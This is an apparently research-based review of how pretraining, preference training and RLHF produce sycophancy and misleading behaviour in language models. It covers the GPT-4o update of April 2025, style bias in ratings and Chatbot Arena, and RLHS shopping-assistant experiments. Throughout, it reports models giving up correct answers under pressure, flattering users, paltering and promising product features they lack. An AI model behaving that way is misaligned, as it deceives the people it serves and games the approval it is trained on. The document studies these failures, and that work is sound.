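Evidence from models that had only learned to continue text was mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in such models, but that a researcher writing as nostalgebraist could not reproduce the result on OpenAI's models of the same kind. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that larger models were more sycophantic, with no obvious reason why size should encourage it. It also reduced sycophancy in Google's Flan-PaLM models without any human ratings, through a short round of extra training on examples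 in which a statement's truth did not depend on the user's opinion. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which the open model OLMo 2 began to follow suggested answers within its first few billion tokens of training text.

Models may learn to agree with users from ordinary text, where an answer suggested earlier in a passage is often the one that follows. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models are swayed by any new claim in a prompt, whoever makes it. If so, some of what researchers measure as sycophancy would have little to do with pleasing the user.

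In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. The researchers measured sycophancy in three ways, before and after training on preferences, which came after the models had learned to continue text and to imitate example answers.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
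| Gives up a right answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came later, during reinforcement learning that based rewards on automatic checks of its answers rather than on anyone's approval.

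The researchers conclude that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models. They acknowledge that larger models may differ, and that other AI models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had also gone through preference training, so human approval may have had an indirect influence.

Another limit is that the preferences in two of the three cases did not come from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 3's developers treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, in about half of their pairs, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in most of the rest. Tülu 3's developers also relied on a GPT judge. The results in the table are therefore better evidence about training on preferences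 in general than about training on human approval.

Blank and colleagues also found a larger rise for OLMo 3 than the three points Yang, Zehr and colleagues reported. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. For Tülu 3 they found a slight decrease, in line with Yang, Zehr and colleagues. The teams used different questions and different kinds of pressure, which may explain the different results for OLMo 3.

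The rise came from training OLMo 3 to write more like Qwen3-32B and less like Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a right answer under pressure, and the training passed this tendency on, even through pairs that had nothing to do with agreement. When the researchers reversed the labels on the Qwen pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs made no difference. The rise occurred even though the pairs mostly discouraged false agreement, since when just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

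Sycophancy can therefore increase during preference training even if the judge dislikes it. Researchers need evidence about the ratings, as well as measurements of sycophancy before and after training, to attribute such an increase to human approval.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when a reward will make a model more sycophantic. The policy that maximises the standard training score, with its drift penalty, multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

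new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(k × reward)

Here k is the optimisation strength. It equals 1/β, so a weaker drift penalty means stronger optimisation. The change in how often the model agrees with a mistaken user is then:

change in agreement = covariance of agreement and e^(k × reward) / average of e^(k × reward)

Both quantities on the right describe the starting model's outputs for a given prompt. The covariance is positive if outputs that agree with the user tend to have higher values of e^(k × reward) than outputs that do not. Since the average is always positive, optimisation increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive. The same formula applies to any other behaviour, such as flattery or false confidence.

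Suppose 30% of the starting model's outputs agree with the user's error, and that these earn exactly 1 more point of reward than the others. At k = 1, each agreeing output gets e, or about 2.72, times the weight of a correcting one:

0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 0.54

Agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. If it started at 1%, the same reward would raise it to only 2.7%.

| Agreement at the start | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
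|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 16.9% |
| 30% | 53.8% | 76.0% | 89.6% |

Earlier training and RLHF can therefore both contribute to sycophancy. A biased reward has more to amplify in a model that already agrees with mistaken users fairly often, while a model that rarely does so is partly protected, at least until optimisation becomes strong.

The average reward does not always determine whether optimisation makes agreement more or less common. Suppose agreeing outputs always earn 1 point, while corrections earn nothing 95% of the time and 5 points the other 5%, for an average of 0.25. Under weaker optimisation (k = 0.5), agreement rises slightly, from 30% to 31%. Under stronger optimisation (k = 1), it drops to 12% because the few 5-point corrections dominate. Weak and strong optimisation against the same reward can thus push a model in opposite directions, which may partly explain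 the mixed results in Claude 2.

### From biased raters to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues traced the reward back to the people whose choices produced it. Their measure of labeller bias uses only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's error and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

log-odds = ln(share who prefer agreement / share who prefer correction)

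The bias is the average over all such pairs. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time on every pair, the bias is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score agreement 0.41 points higher, and optimisation at k = 1 will raise agreement from 30% to 39%. The 1-point advantage in the earlier example corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 73% of the time.

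Because the measure averages log-odds, it can differ from a simple majority. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is absurd, they prefer agreement 54% of the time overall. Yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A reward model will not fit people's choices perfectly, but the researchers also proved that a large enough bias produces a biased reward despite some error.

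They suggest that raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, ratings from people who wrote the prompts themselves should favor sycophancy more than ratings from independent annotators. Ratings from Chatbot Arena's visitors, who wrote their own prompts, fit this conjecture on invalid moral claims, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to test it properly.

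### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest an answer or challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

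The researchers then had a different model answer the same prompts and used best-of-N sampling to select among its answers. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, when it had learned from examples alone.

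The results supported the prediction about direction, but the 30–40% figure is less certain. The team produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, one to support the user and the other to put accuracy first. The reward models may have given higher scores for an encouraging tone or a particular length rather than for agreement, and the team did not control for either. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and no people judged the answers.

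A possible remedy, based on the mathematics, is to subtract a fixed amount of reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example with a 1-point advantage, subtracting 1 point would keep agreement at 30%. The researchers proved that this kind of correction disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible, but they did not try it. A developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the user's claims were false. False claims are hardest to identify on the questions where raters make mistakes.

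AI judges can also favour agreement, although Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human raters with written rules or AI oversight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small Llama models trained on these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that favoured the opposite values. The effect was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

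### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

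OpenAI's short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the reward for a ChatGPT model combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

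OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a sycophantic answer 1 point lower than an honest one, while user ratings score it 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the sycophantic answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the sycophantic answer scores 0.2 points higher. By Shapira and colleagues' condition, training would then increase sycophancy instead of reducing it, even though neither signal's scores had changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

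OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the formal tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

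The user trial relied on much the same kind of judgment that had supplied part of the reward, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this weakness in 2019. If people like being agreed with in the moment, agreement will earn reward during training and then appear as an improvement in the trial.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In its first post, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses.

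### What OpenAI's account can establish

OpenAI is the best source for what it added to the reward, what its tests found and why it released the model. Its admission that it did so despite testers' doubts is credible because it reflects badly on the company. People outside OpenAI could observe the behaviour directly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode, for instance, describes a model that endorsed harmful ideas.

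The cause is much less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part" and described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the problem. It did not say how sycophantic the model was before and after the update, or how much the new feedback signal contributed. The obvious test would be to retrain the model without user ratings and change nothing else. OpenAI reported no such test, and nobody else has the data or the model to run one. Controlled experiments with simulated user feedback can isolate the cause, and researchers have run some, but they cannot confirm what happened inside ChatGPT.

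The failure also differed from the one in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. OpenAI described flattery and poor emotional judgment, but gave no figures for factual accuracy or for how many users believed something false as a result. Some users also reacted badly, and feedback after the release was one of the reasons OpenAI withdrew the update. The episode is good evidence that a model can do well on users' immediate ratings while behaving in a way its developer considers harmful, but weaker evidence that those ratings caused the behaviour.

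### Measurements on newer models

Rates of sycophancy now vary widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. The share of answers that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

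The researchers also placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, much as a chatbot with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these figures do not measure the rate in ordinary use. But adding a profile did not change the models' training, so the increase must have come from the added information.

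*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' answers to people describing conflicts at work or in their personal lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell in between. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

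The low rates show that developers can train a capable model that rarely gives in to a mistaken user, at least on these tests. A ranking of finished models does not show how developers achieved this, because it cannot separate the effect of human ratings from the effects of example answers, AI judges or training meant specifically to reduce sycophancy.

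## Confidence, length and style in human ratings

People who rate a model's outputs may reward a confident tone, length or neat formatting, whether or not the output agrees with their own views. They notice these features immediately, while checking a fact takes work.

Researchers have good evidence that raters have this bias and some evidence that reward models learn it. Evidence that models became less accurate because training favored style is much weaker, because most of it comes from comparing finished models that differ in many other ways.

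### Errors hidden by a confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some answers they gave the model a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and for others an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain. They asked one group of crowdworkers to look for errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check facts. Other groups rated each answer's assertiveness and overall quality. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate how many really contained an error.

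| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the faulty assertive answers, compared with 21% of the faulty answers the model gave with no instruction and 57% of those it gave when it was cautious.

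The researchers' own sample was small and also covered answers to two instructions about complexity of language, which leaves about 60 answers for each row and a standard error of around five percentage points. So assertive answers may not have contained more errors than ordinary ones. But the error rates that the crowdworkers and the researchers found in assertive answers differ by about 22 points, which is too much to attribute to sampling. The researchers knew what they were testing and concede that their judgments were not strictly unbiased.

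Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality scores (0.68). This alone does not show that tone raised the scores, since people may describe an answer as assertive because it is good. The hidden instructions are better evidence. They had a modest effect, with assertive answers scoring slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers scoring lowest.

In another test, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and a factual error lowered it much less. People also found it hard to judge facts separately from other qualities. When the researchers paired an answer with a different prompt, people marked it as less factual, although its facts were the same. Longer answers also scored higher, until they became repetitive.

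### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena, whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train one of their reward models, also uses those votes to rank models. Visitors don't know which models they are comparing. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". They convert votes into scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, except that each model gets one score for all its answers. On the site's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

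P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of its contests.

A vote does not record why the visitor preferred an answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the effect of length and formatting from the rest. With a single style feature, the adjusted formula is:

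log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (difference in style)

The votes determine both the strengths and the weight. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.58, and usually writes longer answers. If votes across the site show that this difference in length adds 0.40 to A's log-odds, the remaining lead is 0.18. A would then win only about 54% of the time if their answers were equally long.

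The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, down the ranking and moved Claude models up. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emojis and positive or negative tone.

These results are good evidence that style is associated with votes, but weaker evidence of how much of that association is bias. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model deserves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers might also tend to be better. The site's founders had earlier found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert ratings, so visitors were probably responding to more than style. However, experts may like long answers too.

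### A model tuned for votes

By 2025 developers had strong reasons to want a high rank. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. That April, Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one the public could download. The entered version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

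LMArena, which runs the site, then published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". AI News reported that when LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

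Meta said it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the entry's name included "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions. LMArena later changed its policy.

The episode shows that a developer can tune a model to win many more votes. The published contests don't establish that the tuned version was less accurate than the public one, because they record votes and not whether the answers were right. They also don't include how Meta trained the model, so the two versions may have differed in more than style.

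### Annotators who defended answers they had not chosen

Developers usually train reward models on choices by paid annotators, who may be more careful than visitors to a website. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well such annotators keep track of their own choices, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the best-known version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had picked it.

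Wu hired 50 people through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the collection of human comparisons that Sharma and colleagues had used to study sycophancy. After ten of these choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked the participant to explain the choice. In four cases, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

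Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. One had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and "the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and the sun". The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Many of the explanations were less striking. Wu used language models to sort them, then checked the results by hand.

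| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| The participant noticed the swap | 9.0% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the answer the participant had not chosen. In a third of cases, people seem to have remembered what they liked about their real choice without noticing, or at least without mentioning, that the page showed the other answer. Participants also saw only one answer when explaining their choice, while professional annotation tools often keep both on the screen.

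Wu's experiment suggests that people often have only a weak grasp of what they preferred and why. The 91% figure doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, because Wu made each swap after the person had chosen, when ordinary annotation would already have saved the real choice. A more direct sign of unreliable labels is that Wu's participants picked the same answer as the original HH-RLHF annotators only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, though some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

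### What a reward model learns from unreliable labels

Wu next trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of its labels at random. The models' accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30%. But swapping 16% of the labels halved a small model's average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers, and swapping 33% did the same for a larger model.

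Simple arithmetic explains why these two measures diverge. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of the labels then get swapped. A now wins this share of the recorded comparisons:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A is still ahead, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly ranks A above B. But A's advantage in reward shrinks from ln(70/30), or 0.85, to ln(58/42), or 0.32. If the drift penalty stays the same, training will push the policy less strongly towards A.

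Mistakes concentrated on close calls did much more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward, the signal nearly disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. One would expect tired or hurried annotators to make mistakes most often on close calls.

Unreliable labels also made the reward depend more on length. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16, which could reflect a preference for length or longer answers sometimes being better. With 30% of the labels swapped, the correlation rose to 0.29. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the reward model still tended to rank longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.39). Noisy labels can therefore increase a bias towards length even if annotators' preference for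 long answers hasn't grown.

Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, not for reinforcement learning, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted model's scores for its picks still rose as the number of answers grew, but this was bound to happen because adding answers can never lower the highest score. The judging model was trained on the same annotators' labels, so this test could not detect mistakes the annotators shared.

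Replacing annotators with language models brings other problems. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this. But when Wu described the choice correctly and then urged the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adds that AI judges can favour longer answers, their own answers, or whichever answer comes first.

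### Have models become more confident and less accurate?

Hosking and colleagues reported what they called preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive than their quality justifies. At the same quality score, people rated Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, as more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had trained on preference scores in a different way. The two models also differ in size and training data.

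In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 in three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which came from an open scientific collaboration. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and rearranging information such as schedules. The researchers classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

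Later models were right more often, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, an RLHF model from 2022, and had almost vanished by GPT-4. It also increased little as questions got harder.

Suppose an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while a later one gets 60 right, 35 wrong and avoids 5. The later model gets twice as many right, but when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 88% of the time, up from 29%. Whether that is worse depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose is more dangerous than no answer, but a wrong guess at an anagram does almost no harm.

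The team also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether responses were correct. They typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. Their mistakes were rare only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which anyone can check quickly.

The difference between the early and later models does not establish that RLHF taught the models to bluff, because the early models seldom declined in the way a careful person would. Nobody had trained them to follow instructions, so their avoidant responses were mostly text that did not amount to an answer. Some later models said more often that they did not know, though not consistently.

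The comparison also can't separate RLHF from other changes. OpenAI changed the size, data and training of its GPT models over these years and did not disclose the size of GPT-4. LLaMA and BLOOM are more informative, because some of their models come in pairs with the same initial training. The chat version of each LLaMA 2 model received RLHF, but also several kinds of safety training. BLOOM's developers trained the later versions on examples of many tasks, without RLHF, and these models also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Among models with only the initial training, wrong answers also became more common with size. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers' habit of penalising hedged answers contributed, but the BLOOM results show that the pattern can arise without RLHF.

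*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) gives another reason to consider model size separately. It found that larger models begin an answer with better knowledge but lose accuracy faster as they continue writing. With scale, the initial gap in knowledge shrank by a factor of up to 7, while the rate of decline grew by a factor of up to 39. A preference for long answers could worsen this decline by giving errors more room to accumulate, though the finding concerns size rather than human ratings.

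A study of science summaries found that newer chatbots, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, exaggerated findings more than older ones. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the researchers suggest that the models may have learned to exaggerate from their training texts, or from raters who preferred answers that sounded helpful and widely applicable. They tested neither explanation. Doing so would require training copies of the same starting model with and without human ratings, the kind of comparison Hosking and colleagues recommended for assertiveness in 2023.

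## Advisers trained on users' immediate satisfaction

People often rate advice before they know whether it was good. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a cheap television has the resolution they want. The shopper leaves pleased and learns the truth only after delivery. If the developer collects ratings at the end of the chat, the chatbot gets a higher rating for the false claim than it would have for the truth.

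Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained copies of the same models on satisfaction ratings that customers gave either before or after learning the outcome. Training on the earlier ratings raised ratings while customers made worse purchases, and training on the later ones led to better purchases. A language model played the customer during training, though 200 people later tried two of the finished chatbots.

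### A shop assistant that knows more than the shopper

Each scenario in the main task offered three products of one kind, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot received the whole list, while the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. The customer needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios also wanted the lowest price. The list marked some features as "not specified", so the chatbot did not know about those either.

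The researchers scored each decision by its utility to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the essential feature scores −1. For a suitable product the score depends on the price:

utility = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

If two of the televisions have 8K resolution and cost $800 and $1,000, a customer scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.8 for buying the other.

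Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, played the customer. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. The team collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. They used them to fit a reward model for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and also to train with DPO, which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

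As training on immediate satisfaction went on, ratings rose and utility fell. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the customer gave feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | PPO | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Before the outcome | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
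| After a simulated outcome | DPO | 0.35 | +0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 corresponds to 4.9 out of 5. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product without the feature they needed. They would have done better to buy nothing. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and online courses.

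### Feedback after the outcome

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, as before. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television has 4K resolution, and the customer gives feedback with that in mind.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot's influence on what customers expect. Customers who give feedback at the end of a chat rate the outcome they expect, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. A false promise does not help when the feedback is based on a simulated outcome, because that outcome does not depend on what the chatbot promised. In the theory of partial observability, the evaluator misjudges what has already happened, while here customers misjudge what will happen.

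The simulation does not have to be very accurate for this to work. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, utility under PPO still reached +0.12, compared with +0.18 when the much larger model simulated them. The smaller model made more mistakes, but the chatbot could not cause them by overpraising a product. The method therefore removes the reward for misleading the customer, but other errors in the feedback can remain. For example, a simulator that consistently overrated one brand could still teach the chatbot to recommend it.

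The researchers also proved that feedback becomes more reliable as the evaluator sees further into the future. The proof assumes that later events count for less, with each step worth a fraction γ of the one before. If the evaluator sees N steps, the events they miss can distort a comparison by at most:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over one point, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight and about 0.05 points after 50 steps. The result applies to evaluators who correctly judge what they see.

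In most of the experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought, so the chatbot could still mislead them about the alternatives. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said the $950 one was the only option that did. The customer bought it and scored 0.81. The simulated outcome would not have revealed the cheaper machine, so the feedback could not penalise the chatbot for leaving it out. Liang and colleagues report this as a failure of their method. They also tested a version in which the customer learned everything about all three products, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

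### How the assistant's claims changed

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, examined what the models trained on immediate satisfaction told customers. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the chatbot's product list marked the essential feature as present, marked it as absent, or left it unspecified. Another language model then classified the chatbot's answers. The table gives the share that claimed the feature was present.

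| Product list | Llama 3 8B before | After | Llama 2 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Llama 3 expressed uncertainty about 62.3% of the unspecified features before training and 9.7% afterwards. Both models learned to promise the feature most of the time, regardless of what the list contained.

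Some answers misled customers without saying anything false. In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The starting model recommended the cheapest vacuum that certainly had the filter, at $302. The trained model recommended a $268 vacuum that "may meet your requirement", although the list did not specify its filter. It praised this vacuum's price and bagless design, and mentioned the $302 vacuum only as a more expensive alternative.

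The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. According to an AI judge, paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shopping task, and unsupported claims rose by 55.6. The increases were much smaller in conversations the training didn't cover. On a second set of prompts, in which the model played many other kinds of adviser, both rose by less than 10 points, and on political questions by about 4.

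These categories are harder to measure than false claims about a product. When 1,200 people labelled a sample of answers, they barely agreed on which ones contained paltering or vague wording. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the category.

Paltering also harmed customers more after training. With the other kinds of misleading language held constant, it lowered their utility by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. The researchers describe this as an effect on human decisions, but in the human studies they report, people only labelled answers, so the customers were probably simulated.

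### The Bullshit Index

The paper takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined "bullshit" as speech made without regard for whether it is true. Lying doesn't fit this definition, because what a liar says depends on what the liar believes.

To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues compared the model's claims with its beliefs. They asked the model whether a product had a feature, allowed only "yes" or "no", and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated a correlation between these beliefs and the claims it had made to customers:

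r = (average belief when it claimed the feature − average belief when it did not) / (standard deviation of belief) × √(q(1 − q))

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here q is the share of cases in which the model claimed the feature. If claims always match confident beliefs, r is 1 and the index is 0. If claims always contradict those beliefs, r is −1 and the index is also 0. If claims are unrelated to beliefs, the index is 1.

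Training on immediate satisfaction raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665, which means the strength of the correlation fell from about 0.62 to 0.34. The association between claims and the product list also weakened, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The team concluded from this that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the facts than confused about them. Their main evidence is that the trained model often claimed a product had a feature even when it assigned a low probability to that being true. If training had made the model believe that every product was suitable, those low probabilities should have disappeared.

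### Did the model still know the facts?

The researchers compared the model's claims with the facts and with its beliefs. To establish that the model still tracked the truth, they would also need to compare its beliefs with the facts after training, and they give no figure for that. The index cannot replace this comparison, because it would also rise towards 1 for a model whose claims stayed the same but whose beliefs became random, even though that model would be confused rather than uncommitted.

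The belief measure causes a second problem. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" even when the list did not specify the feature, so it could not give the accurate answer, that nobody knows. Claims about unspecified features increased the most, so the measure is least informative where behaviour changed most. The cases in which the list said the feature was absent are better evidence, because "no" is the correct answer. In those cases, the trained Llama 3 model still promised the feature 67.9% of the time.

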